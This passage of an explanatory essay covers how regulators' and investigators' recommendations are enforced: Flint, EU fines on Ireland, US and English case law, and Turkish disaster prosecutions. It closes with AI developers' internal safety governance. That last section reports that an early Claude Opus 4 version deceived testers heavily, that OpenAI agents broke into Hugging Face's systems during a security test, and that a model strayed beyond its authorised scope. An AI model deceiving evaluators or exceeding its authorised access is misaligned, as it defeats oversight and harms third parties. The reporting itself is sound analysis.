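The company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government opposed the request in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, and the Court declined in 2003. The disagreement therefore remains, and the EPA's position has since weakened. The Tenth Circuit had found the law ambiguous and deferred to the EPA's reasonable interpretation, as *Chevron* (1984) then required. In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. That decision left earlier rulings in place, but an appeals court that takes up overfiling for the first time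 must now decide for itself what the law means.

### A threat to Arizona

The power to withdraw approval can work as a threat. Arizona is one of the states that run their own workplace-safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as OSHA's. In April 2022 OSHA proposed to revoke its final approval of Arizona's programme, saying that the state had repeatedly failed to keep up with federal requirements. For instance, Arizona had not matched an increase in federal maximum fines or adopted OSHA's emergency COVID-19 standard for health care.

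Revoking final approval would have been a middle course, in which Arizona could have kept its programme but federal inspectors could have enforced the rules alongside the state's own. After OSHA proposed this, Arizona changed its law on penalties, adopted overdue standards and created a procedure for emergency rules. OSHA withdrew the proposal in February 2023, about ten months after making it.

The timing suggests that the threat worked, though Arizona might have made some of the changes anyway. The threat was also more believable than a threat to take over completely, because OSHA could carry it out without replacing every Arizona inspector. A state will ignore a threat of withdrawal if it thinks the agency would rather tolerate the breach than run the programme.

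### Ireland and the Derrybrien wind farm

The European Union usually can't send in its own officials to enforce environmental law, so it puts pressure on the national government. Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission first sends the government a formal notice and considers its answer. If the Commission is not satisfied, it issues a "reasoned opinion" with a deadline, and may then take the country to the EU's Court of Justice, which can declare that the country has broken EU law.

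A country that ignores the ruling usually faces a fine only after a second case, under Article 260. The Court can then impose a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both. (If a country has failed to report how it put a directive into national law, the Court can fine it in the first case.)

In October 2003 a peat slide during construction of a wind farm at Derrybrien, in County Galway, polluted a river and killed tens of thousands of fish. Ireland had allowed the project without a proper environmental impact assessment. The Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in July 2008, but it still did not carry out the assessment. Ireland argued that the permits were final and that its own law gave it no way to reopen them. In November 2019 the Court rejected that argument and ordered Ireland to pay a lump sum of 5 million euros, plus 15,000 euros a day until it complied.

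The operator, a subsidiary of a state-owned electricity company, applied for retrospective approval in 2020. The planning board refused in February 2022, and the company decided to close the wind farm. The fines seem to have prompted the application within months, after the 2008 ruling had failed to do so for eleven years. But they came sixteen years after the slide, and taxpayers paid them, including people who had no say in the permits. An assessment before construction might have found that the peat was unstable. A late one could only help decide what to do with turbines that had been running for years.

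### Binding the Irish data regulator

EU data-protection law gives a central board a more precise power, which applies to one decision at a time. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment. For Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Irish regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the heads of the national regulators, settles the dispute by vote. The Irish regulator must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

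Complaints filed in May 2018 said that Meta had no valid legal basis for using personal data to target advertising. Meta argued that its contract with users gave it one. The Irish regulator accepted this argument in its draft decision, but proposed to fine Facebook 28 to 36 million euros for not being open enough with users. In December 2022 the Board rejected the contract argument and required a larger fine. Facebook was fined 210 million euros, almost six times the top of the Irish range. In a separate case about sending data to the United States, the Irish regulator had proposed no fine, but it fined Meta 1.2 billion euros in May 2023 after the Board's decision.

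The Board had also told the Irish regulator to investigate further how Meta used sensitive data. The regulator challenged this in court, arguing that the Board could settle disputes about a draft but could not direct an independent regulator to open a new investigation. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge on 29 January 2025. It held that the Board can require a wider investigation when another regulator has properly objected that the original investigation left something out. Without that power, a national regulator could protect a company by defining its inquiry narrowly, and other regulators could dispute only what it had chosen to examine.

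The Board can thus overrule one decision without taking over the whole Irish regulator. But its ordinary procedure begins only when there is a draft to object to, so a regulator can still delay a case by taking years to write one. More than four and a half years passed between the complaints about Meta's advertising and the fines. An urgent procedure exists too. In July 2023 Norway's regulator temporarily banned some of Meta's targeted advertising there, and by the end of October the Board had instructed Ireland to impose a ban across the European Economic Area. (The EU AI Act takes a different route for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission supervises directly.)

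### Why central agencies hesitate

Flint shows why the harshest powers are hard to use. The EPA's water grant to Michigan averaged $4.2 million a year and supported more than 11,000 water systems, or about $380 each. Withholding it because of Flint would have hurt thousands of systems that had done nothing wrong. Withdrawing Michigan's primacy would have left the EPA to supervise every water system in the state.

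The EPA had agreed in advance to part of the enforcement gap that it later had to deal with. An EPA contractor found in 2010 that Michigan had stopped carrying out ten federal drinking-water requirements to save money, and by 2015 the number had risen to eleven. The EPA's Region 5 office approved these "disinvestments" every year, describing them as an innovative way to cope with shrinking budgets. Under one of them, Michigan no longer penalised water systems for failing to submit a form showing where they had sampled for lead.

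Overriding a state can also strain the EPA's relationship with it, and regional officials need the state's cooperation on every other water system. The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that Region 5's wish to preserve its partnership with Michigan had limited its oversight. Before Flint, emergency orders to cities in states with primacy were rare. The vast majority of the recorded orders were in Wyoming and Indian country, where the EPA enforces the rules itself and has no state regulator to override.

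After Flint, the inspector general's office asked for clearer guidance and more training. Giles (2017), then head of the EPA's enforcement office, accepted both. In 2018 the inspector general's office also asked for a policy setting out the steps the EPA would take when a state failed to act. Such a policy could make intervention easier, because a regional official who follows a published timetable is harder to accuse of seeking conflict with the state.

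But in 2018 the EPA still resisted one of the nine recommendations in the second report, which asked it to check every year that states were enforcing all of the lead rule. It proposed instead to develop an approach or a pilot with the states. The EPA Office of Inspector General understandably did not accept this, since deference to a state had just contributed to the delay in Flint.

### When the local authority is right

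A central agency can also be wrong, and local discretion can limit the damage. OSHA faulted Arizona for not adopting its emergency COVID-19 standard, but OSHA had withdrawn most of that standard in December 2021, four months before it threatened the state. OSHA withdrew it because it could not finish a permanent version in time, so the withdrawal does not prove that Arizona was right to refuse. But a state that had adopted the standard promptly would soon have had to decide whether to keep it.

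The federal rule was partly at fault in Flint. It allowed one home in ten to exceed 15 ppb of lead, by any amount, before a city had to warn the public, and it did not require the state to tell the EPA when a city changed its water source. The state regulator was wrong about the law, but the law was less clear than it should have been. The EPA acknowledged in its November 2015 memo that people had interpreted the corrosion rules differently.

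These examples support letting local authorities disagree openly, especially when they want to be stricter, but not letting them tell an overseer that a city treats its water when it doesn't. A takeover power can allow for this difference if the central agency sets a minimum and requires states to give reasons for departing from it. Michigan has since used its freedom to be stricter by adopting its own lead rules in 2018, which required water systems to replace their lead service lines, generally within twenty years, and lowered the action level to 12 ppb starting in 2025. The EPA did not adopt a lower federal level until October 2024, when it chose 10 ppb.

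## What national courts can do before and after a disaster

People who live near a known danger can go to court if neither the local authority nor the central agency deals with it. Before the danger causes harm, a judge may be able to order a repair, a closure or a decision. Afterwards, courts can award damages and punish those responsible. Nearly all these remedies work better against someone who broke a specific rule than against someone who rejected good advice.

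### Suing the operator

The operator is usually the simplest party to sue. If it is breaking a safety rule, a neighbour can ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, with penalties for disobedience. To get one from a US federal court before the full trial, the neighbour must show that they will probably win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order would serve the public interest. A city with only one rubbish tip could use the last two requirements to argue against closing it, but would find it harder to argue against installing gas drains. An order can also come too late. The suit to close the Ümraniye tip had been pending for eight months when the methane exploded.

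Many US environmental laws also allow "citizen suits", in which private people sue whoever is breaking the law. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, they must give 60 days' notice before suing, and they can't sue if the state or the EPA is already diligently pursuing the same breach in court.

In Flint, such a suit came too late to prevent the poisoning, but it secured a repair that years of correspondence between regulators had not. A group of pastors, a resident and two campaign organisations sued city and state officials in January 2016. That November a judge ordered bottled water for every home without a working filter. Under a settlement in March 2017, Michigan agreed to pay for new water pipes at thousands of homes. The city then fell so far behind that the judge held it in contempt in 2024.

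Claimants in a US federal court also need "standing", which means they must have suffered or face a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A family living fifty metres from a leaking tip could easily show this in a suit against the operator. Suing a regulator is harder, because the family must show that enforcement would have changed what the operator did. According to *Law Enforcement as Political Question*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, the Supreme Court has severely limited standing to challenge government inaction.

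### Suing the regulator

The leading US case on regulators that decline to enforce began when prisoners facing lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to intervene. They complained that the states would kill them with drugs the FDA had approved only for medical uses. The agency refused, saying that its jurisdiction was unclear and that it would in any case use its discretion not to act, because it saw no serious danger to public health.

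In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the prisoners should lose, and eight adopted a general presumption that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Their main reason was that agencies have limited staff and money, and a judge who sees one complaint can't tell which other cases the agency would have to drop. They also compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to charge someone, and noted that an agency that refuses to act generally isn't coercing anyone. That last reason is weak for safety law, since the people beside a tip may lose more from inaction than an operator would lose from an order.

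Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must enforce. In an earlier case about union elections, courts could review the Labor Secretary's refusal to sue because the law said the Secretary "shall" investigate complaints and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. The food and drug law in *Chaney* only authorised the FDA to act. The majority left open whether courts could review a refusal based solely on the agency's belief that it lacked jurisdiction, or a general policy so extreme that it amounted to "an abdication of its statutory responsibilities".

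It is unclear what would count as abdication. Michigan's "disinvestments" probably would not, because they covered only part of the drinking-water programme. Velikonja, in *Accountability for Nonenforcement*, observes that agencies can generally defend even large changes in enforcement as reasoned policy shifts, which *Chaney* then protects from review.

A claimant who gets past *Chaney* faces a second obstacle. In the Supreme Court case *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservation groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. A statute required the bureau to keep the land suitable for that protection. The groups relied on a clause of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets courts compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

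The Court held unanimously that the clause covers only a discrete action that the law requires. The bureau had to protect the land, but it could choose how, so there was no single act for a judge to order. The groups also cited the bureau's plan for one area, in which the bureau said it would monitor the area and close it if warranted. The Court treated this as a statement of intentions that depended on money and other priorities.

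Konrad's *The Shrinking Scope of Judicial Review* criticises *Norton* as a narrow reading of the clause. The Court reasoned that broad orders would have judges supervising an agency's daily work, and that agencies would write vaguer plans if courts enforced them. The second point is plausible and also applies to accepted recommendations, since officials have good reason not to promise a completion date if they know a court will enforce it.

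### Why a refused recommendation gives a court so little to enforce

Under these two decisions, a claimant can seldom enforce a recommendation directly. The recommendation doesn't make the repair legally required, so under *Norton* a court can't order it. If the recommendation asked a regulator to take enforcement action and the regulator refused, *Chaney* usually prevents courts from reviewing the refusal.

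A recommendation is more useful as evidence. If a regulation already requires gas drains, neighbours can sue a tip's operator for breaching it, and an expert's report that the tip has no drains helps to prove the breach. They cannot do this when the overseer recommends something that no rule requires, as the CSB often does.

A duty to reply is easier to enforce than the recommendation itself, because a reply is a discrete action with a deadline. If the Transportation Secretary ignored an NTSB recommendation for more than 90 days, a court could probably order a reply, provided someone had standing to sue. But under *Norton*, a court enforcing a deadline can't dictate the content of the decision, so the Secretary could lawfully reject the recommendation as too expensive.

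Justice Marshall proposed a different rule in *Chaney*. Courts would review an agency's refusal to enforce as they review its other decisions, but would defer if the agency gave a sensible reason, such as more pressing work elsewhere. This rule seems better suited to safety, because an agency that had considered the danger would rarely lose, while a court would have no reasoning to defer to if the agency had never considered it. The drawback is that agencies would have to defend thousands of routine decisions in court and might use inspectors' time to write reasons for them.

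### How English courts treat duties and discretion

English judges also distinguish between what an authority must do and what it may do, but they look more closely at how it uses its discretion. Anyone with a "sufficient interest", often including campaign groups, can apply for judicial review. Applicants need the court's permission and must normally apply promptly and within three months. The court can quash a decision, declare it unlawful or make a mandatory order.

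In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers complained about milk prices, and the minister refused to refer the complaint to a committee that an Act of Parliament had set up to investigate. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the purposes of the Act, and told him to reconsider. He then referred the complaint and the committee upheld it, but the ruling did not require him to follow the committee's recommendation, and he declined to do so.

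The Court of Appeal came close to answering the abdication question the same year, in *ex parte Blackburn*. London's police commissioner had told his officers, in effect, to stop enforcing the gaming laws against clubs. The judges said he could set priorities but could not decide never to enforce a law. They made no order, because he had undertaken to withdraw the instruction.

English courts can order the government to act when its legal duty is specific. Britain had been breaking legal limits on nitrogen dioxide since 2010, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ordered the government to produce new air-quality plans by the end of the year. The government met the deadline, but the High Court found the plans unlawful in 2016 and their replacement partly unlawful in 2018. Courts can keep rejecting inadequate plans, but people remain exposed to the pollution in the meantime.

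The most helpful English case for overseers that can only advise may be *Bradley* (2008). It concerned the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments. The Ombudsman had found that official leaflets misled people about the security of their workplace pensions, and the minister rejected the finding. The Court of Appeal held that he needed cogent reasons to reject a finding, and that preferring his own view was not enough. He could still refuse the Ombudsman's recommendations.

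It is uncertain whether judges would extend this rule to coroners or accident investigators, but it would suit both well. An official could still refuse a repair because of its cost, but would need good evidence to deny that the danger existed.

### Claims for damages

The prospect of paying damages after one disaster may make an authority take the next warning more seriously. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees. It excludes claims based on a "discretionary function or duty", and the Supreme Court has developed a two-step test for what that covers.

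The test comes from the Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz caught severe polio as a baby after taking an oral vaccine. His family alleged that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that the regulations required, and had approved a batch that failed safety standards. A court must ask:

1. Did the official have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action, the exception does not apply.
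2. If so, was it the kind of choice that the exception protects, one grounded in social, economic or political policy?

The Berkovitz family could go ahead with their claims because, if their allegations were true, officials had broken rules that left them no choice.

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second step much easier for the government. A shareholder blamed federal regulators for losses at a savings institution after they became involved in its daily management. The Court held that a decision only has to be "susceptible to policy analysis", whether or not the official thought about policy when making it. If the rules give officials discretion, courts presume that they based their decisions on policy.

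Suppose a federal official receives a recommendation to install gas drains at a government rubbish tip:

- If a regulation requires the drains, the official has no choice, and a claim can survive the first step.
- An official who weighs the cost and refuses is protected, even if the decision was foolish.
- If the official leaves the letter in a drawer, the government can argue under *Gaubert* that leaving the tip alone was still a choice that *could* have rested on policy. Courts don't all accept this argument when the failure looks like plain carelessness.
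- If the official approves the drains and an engineer then installs them badly, the exception is less likely to apply, because following a technical standard is seldom a policy choice.

The third case is troubling because officials who say nothing may get the same protection as those who give reasons for refusing a recommendation. *Susceptible to Faulty Analysis* (1997), a law review article, proposed protecting only officials who had the authority to consider policy and actually did so. This rule would give officials a reason to record why they refused a recommendation, but it would also make trials longer, since lawyers would have to question officials about their reasoning.

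Under the present test, the government can win even in cases that seem to be about ordinary maintenance. The Department of Justice relied on the discretionary function exception in a case about a deteriorating historic walkway at Arlington National Cemetery, which the authorities had neither repaired nor warned visitors about. The visitor who sued lost in the appeals court and asked the Supreme Court to intervene. In another case, a 370-pound mountain goat known to be aggressive killed a hiker in a national park. An appeals court held that the exception covered the park's decision to use non-lethal methods. According to Advocate Magazine's *The Federal Tort Claim Act and the discretionary function exception*, one judge dissented because formal park policy was to protect the public from dangerous animals.

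English law reaches a similar result without a statutory exception. In *Stovin v Wise* (1996), a county council knew that a bank of earth beside a road junction blocked drivers' view. It asked the railway company that owned the land to let it remove the bank, which would have cost less than £1,000. The company didn't reply and the council didn't follow up. Months later a motorcyclist was badly injured in a collision there. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the council owed him no damages for failing to use its powers.

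The majority worried that liability would push councils to spend on roads at the expense of schools or care. That argument is reasonable for most hazards but unconvincing on these facts, because the council had already decided that the work was worth paying for.

### The Flint claims against the federal government

Flint residents brought more than a dozen lawsuits against Michigan, the city, and officials and employees, according to CNN's *Flint Water Crisis Fast Facts* (2026). In 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $626 million, of which Michigan agreed to pay $600 million. The settlement did not resolve the claims against the United States over the EPA's slow response.

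The government argued that the discretionary-function exception protected the EPA. In 2019 a federal judge disagreed and let the claims go ahead. The statute's emergency section says that the EPA "may" act, which suggests a choice. But under the ordinary enforcement section, if the EPA finds a violation, it "shall" notify the state, and "shall" issue an order or sue if the state does not act. That duty begins only when the agency makes a finding, and the government can argue that when to make one was a matter of judgement. The residents must also prove that quicker action would have reduced the harm to them.

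A trial of the first test claims lasted more than a month and ended in March 2026. Federal judges decide such claims without a jury, and both sides then submitted hundreds of pages of proposed findings that gave conflicting accounts of the EPA's role, as Dorsey reported in *EPA, Flint Plaintiffs Clash Over Facts After Bellwether Trial* (2026). The litigation was still under way on 4 September. According to Dorsey's *Judge Allows Expert Swap in Flint Water Crisis FTCA Case* (2026), the judge let the residents replace a medical expert who had developed Alzheimer's disease, but barred the new expert from carrying out a fresh examination. More than twelve years after the switch to river water, the court had apparently not yet ruled on whether the EPA was liable.

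### When a minister decides whether to allow an investigation

Criminal cases target individuals, who can't pass a prison sentence on to taxpayers. In Turkey, though, a prosecutor generally needs permission from an official's superiors before investigating the official's conduct at work. A 1999 law replaced the 1914 one that applied after the Ümraniye explosion, but kept this requirement. The requirement has a legitimate purpose, because inspectors make enemies and could otherwise spend their careers answering malicious complaints. But the ministry deciding whether to give permission may share the blame for the disaster.

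An explosion at a coal mine in Soma, in western Turkey, killed 301 miners in May 2014. An expert report for the prosecutor found safety faults going back to 2010 and held labour inspectors partly responsible for failing to report them. The prosecutor asked the Labour Ministry for permission to investigate. The ministry refused, but the Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, overturned the refusal because the ministry's inquiry was inadequate. After a second inquiry, the minister refused again. This time the court upheld the refusal, saying it saw no direct causal link between the inspectors' conduct and the explosion.

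In *Abdülkadir Yılmaz and Others (2)* (2020), Turkey's Constitutional Court held that the refusal to allow a criminal investigation of the inspectors had violated the right to life, which requires an effective investigation. The preliminary inquiry was supposed to screen out unjustified accusations, but the people conducting it had dismissed specialists' findings without having any technical expertise themselves. Criminal investigators should have decided whether the inspectors' omissions had caused the deaths. The Court did not say that anyone had to be charged or convicted, and its ruling covered only the inspectors because the expert report had not assessed other ministry officials.

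The decision limits how far a minister can protect staff by disputing the experts. But it came more than five and a half years after the explosion, and a prosecutor who starts that late has to rely on older memories and may find records missing.

### Fifteen years after the Ankara explosions

The Constitutional Court took even longer to rule on the explosions and fires that killed 20 workers on 3 February 2011 in Ostim and İvedik, two industrial zones in Ankara. In 2026 it held that two ministries and local authorities had failed to protect the workers' lives through effective inspection, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's top court faults ministries, local authorities over 2011 blasts*.

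Expert reports and findings in the earlier proceedings had identified several failures. The Labour Ministry had carried out no inspections between 2007 and 2011, and the Industry Ministry had poorly monitored the certification of pressurised equipment. The Ankara city government had not properly supervised a supplier of oxygen cylinders. The district municipality of Yenimahalle had not enforced closure orders against workplaces that allegedly lacked permits. The last failure is especially relevant here because the workplaces stayed open despite orders, which go further than recommendations.

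The Court awarded the applicant, a victim's relative, 30,000 lira (about $630). It sent the case back to an administrative court, which deals with the state's liability and can't convict anyone. The ruling may help the family get more compensation, but it is a weak deterrent because an official who skipped inspections in 2007 could easily have retired by 2026.

### The Kartalkaya hotel fire

A much faster case followed a fire at the Grand Kartal Hotel in Kartalkaya, a ski resort in Bolu province, on 21 January 2025. The fire killed 78 people, 34 of them children. A court convicted 29 of 32 defendants on 31 October, nine months later.

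Eleven defendants received life sentences, including the hotel's owner and members of his family. Three of the eleven were municipal officials: deputy mayor Sedat Gülener, acting fire chief Kenan Coşkun and firefighter İrfan Acar. The court convicted them of killing with "probable intent", which means they foresaw deaths and accepted the risk. Four current or former officials of the provincial administration got 21 years each for the lesser offence of conscious negligence, according to Sabah's *Bolu'daki otel yangını faciasında yeni gelişme*. The mayors in the Ümraniye case, by comparison, had received only suspended fines.

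The prosecutor appealed, arguing among other things that the provincial officials were guilty only of ordinary negligence. In May 2026 a regional appeal court rejected every appeal, and the case now goes to the Court of Cassation, according to Ensonhaber's *Kartalkaya'daki yangın faciası*. The sentences are therefore not yet final.

The authorities had argued from the first days about who should have inspected the hotel. The Culture and Tourism Ministry, which licensed it, said that the municipal fire brigade was responsible for checking fire safety. Bolu's mayor said that the hotel was outside the municipality's boundaries and that the ministry was responsible. Municipal firefighters had visited the hotel in December 2024, after it applied for a fire-safety certificate. They found faults, but the hotel withdrew its application and kept taking guests without fixing them.

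The convictions settled only part of this dispute. Bianet's *Grand Kartal Otel'deki yangında yakınlarını kaybeden aileler Ankara'ya yürüyor* (2026) reported that the victims' families marched to Ankara in July 2026 because officials whom the investigation had found primarily at fault were still not on trial. In November the families took a black wreath to the Justice Ministry and demanded that officials from the Culture and Tourism, Labour and Interior ministries answer in court, according to Bianet's *Kartalkaya Aile Platformu'ndan Adalet Bakanlığı'na siyah çelenk* (2026). Politics may explain the difference in treatment, since the opposition ran the municipality and the government ran the ministries, but the difference alone doesn't prove it.

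Severe sentences could deter officials from ignoring dangers, but could also discourage them from inspecting at all. If a firefighter who saw the faults is sentenced to life in prison and the people who never visited go free, the next inspector can best avoid prosecution by staying away. Prosecuting those who had a duty to inspect and didn't would reduce that incentive.

### Flint's failed prosecutions and the British bill

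Officials can escape trial because of procedural errors as well as permission rules. In January 2021 Michigan charged nine people over the Flint water crisis, including the former governor, Rick Snyder. Prosecutors had used a single judge as a "one-man grand jury" to issue the charges. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that the law gave a judge in that role no power to issue charges, and courts then dismissed the cases.

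In her final report, published in August 2026, Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, blamed the court's ruling and acknowledged that "justice has evaded the people of Flint". *Dana Nessel report defends failed Flint water case. Others unready to forgive* (House, 2026) reports that critics saw this as an attempt to avoid blame. They have a point, since her office chose the unusual procedure. CBS News' *Michigan AG completes Flint water crisis criminal investigation* reports that there will be no state prosecutions, and no court ever decided whether the officials had committed crimes.

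Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require officials to tell inquiries and investigations the truth, even if it damages their reputations. It is known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool football fans. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters. An argument over whether the bill should cover the intelligence services delayed it until the government agreed to include them, with a "secure process" for sensitive material, according to Lawless (2026), in *Britain's Hillsborough Law aims to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*.

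The Hillsborough Law bill passed the House of Commons in July 2026, as Civil Service World reported in *Duty of candour* (2026), and had reached its second reading in the House of Lords by early October. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that it would create offences of breaching the duty of candour and misleading the public, and would replace the old offence of misconduct in public office with two new ones. It would also expand legal aid for bereaved families at inquests and cover some private organisations with safety responsibilities connected to an incident. In late October, an opinion article in PoliticsHome, *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026), argued that the bill needed closer examination.

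The duty of candour applies mainly once an inquiry or investigation has begun, so it would not require anyone to carry out a repair. It might still help indirectly, because an official who expects to have to disclose an ignored warning has more reason to act on it. The same expectation could also lead officials to avoid receiving warnings in writing.

The main remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | When | Who can bring it | What it can force | Main obstacle |
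|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction against an operator | Before harm, or while it continues | A person under threat | A repair, a closure or a safe alternative | Proving the case before the danger materialises |
| US citizen suit | While a breach continues, usually after notice | Anyone with standing | Compliance with a specific legal requirement | A statute must allow it, and a diligent government case can block it |
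| US judicial review of a regulator | After a refusal or missed deadline | A person whom the inaction affects | A discrete action that the law requires | *Chaney* and *Norton* |
| English judicial review | Normally within three months of a decision | Anyone with a sufficient interest | A fresh decision, or performance of a specific duty | The authority may lawfully refuse again |
| Damages claim against the state | After harm | Injured people and bereaved relatives | Compensation | Protection for discretionary decisions, and proof of causation |
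| Prosecution of officials | Usually after harm | Prosecutors | Prison or a fine | Permission rules, procedural errors and proof of personal guilt |
| Complaint to Turkey's Constitutional Court | After ordinary remedies fail | Victims and relatives | New proceedings and some compensation | Years of delay |

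## Who recommends and who decides at AI companies

At Ümraniye, experts found the danger, a national office recommended gas drains, and a city council never installed them. A frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) can fill all three roles itself. Its staff test a model, a group of its managers recommends what to do about the results, and its chief executive decides.

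The developer usually writes the rule too. In a published safety framework, it states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It might find, for example, that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the remedy might be stronger safeguards, more testing or no release. The last step of the chain, punishing a developer that refuses the remedy, is mostly missing, though California can now penalise a developer that breaks its published framework.

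### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's main framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A new model goes through these steps:

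1. Staff run automated tests and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If it has, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
4. The group recommends release, more evaluation or stronger safeguards.
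5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses the chair. Leadership can also decide without the group's advice, because the group has no power to "filibuster" under the company's Preparedness Framework. This rule sensibly prevents the group from vetoing a launch by never giving an opinion, but it also lets a chief executive in a hurry skip the advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. Neither promise clearly obliges the company to tell the public that the group advised against a release.

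The board committee can halt a release, which gives it more power than the advisory group. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors the restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that the company had not resisted.

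Those delays are good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. Its independence is less certain. Kolter is the only nonprofit director who doesn't also sit on the company's board, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Part-time directors without staff mostly have to rely on what the company's managers tell them.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

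Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. In February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3, which it described as voluntary. Version 3 added Risk Reports, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company is continuing to develop and release them.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give their approval when the company justifies going ahead partly by "marginal risk", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Marginal risk is the danger Anthropic's model adds to what other developers have already created. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company designed the Trust to elect a majority of the board. This gives the Trust real influence over who runs the company,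 but replacing directors is a slow way to reverse a particular release.

GovAI also notes that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to signal that danger across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Doing so would be more candid than staying silent, and legislators could act on the warning, but Anthropic would still be adding to the danger.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust authority to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Managers therefore can't pick a lenient reviewer without the Trust's approval, but they can still disagree with a reviewer's findings.

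The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left decisions to councils within Google. When a model came close to a dangerous capability, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council had to review and approve the response plan. This gave them more formal authority than a council that only advises, but the framework named no outside body that could reverse their decisions.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who may reverse the decision |
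|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board; the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Internal risk staff, with some outside reviewers | Management; the board and the Trust must also approve some marginal-risk decisions | The board, most of whose members the Trust elects |
| Google DeepMind | Internal testing and safety teams | Corporate councils | No outside body named |

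### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers. They can report their findings to developers and advise ministers or officials, but they have no power of their own to demand access to a model, delay its release or require a safeguard.

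AI companies have still voluntarily given outside testers more access to their models. Haven (2024) reports in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had let the British institute test models before release, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August. A year later OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that it had worked with both governments' testers and given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model.

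When the American agreements were new, Haven asked what would happen if the testers identified a safety problem. Legally, the developer decides what to do about it. The developer doesn't even have to reply to either institute, whereas the Transportation Secretary must reply to the NTSB's recommendations.

### Advice that developers followed

In spring 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much deception that it advised against deploying that version, publicly or internally. Anthropic trained the model further, released a later version in May, and published Apollo's advice in the system card, a report on the model's tests.

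This is close to how a recommendation should work. Apollo found a fault, Anthropic says it largely fixed it before release, and the public could read the original warning. But readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's word that the later version was better. The advice was also fairly easy to follow, because Apollo had objected to an unfinished version that Anthropic was still training.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 probably cost more. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The following month OpenAI announced that it was slowing its training while it adopted new safeguards, both because of the break-in and because its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, affecting OpenAI's latest models. Reuters then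 reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence that AI companies do not always put a launch first. They are weaker evidence that the companies follow safety advice, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the Safety Advisory Group recommended in each case, or whether the chief executive would have stopped without the publicity over Hugging Face.

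The August restart also tested OpenAI's framework, whose rules for Critical capabilities require the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that by September OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical in cyber without making the update. OpenAI did add protections, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. It could argue that these met the purpose of the rule, but it was both setting the standard and judging its own compliance.

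### Warnings that did not stop the work

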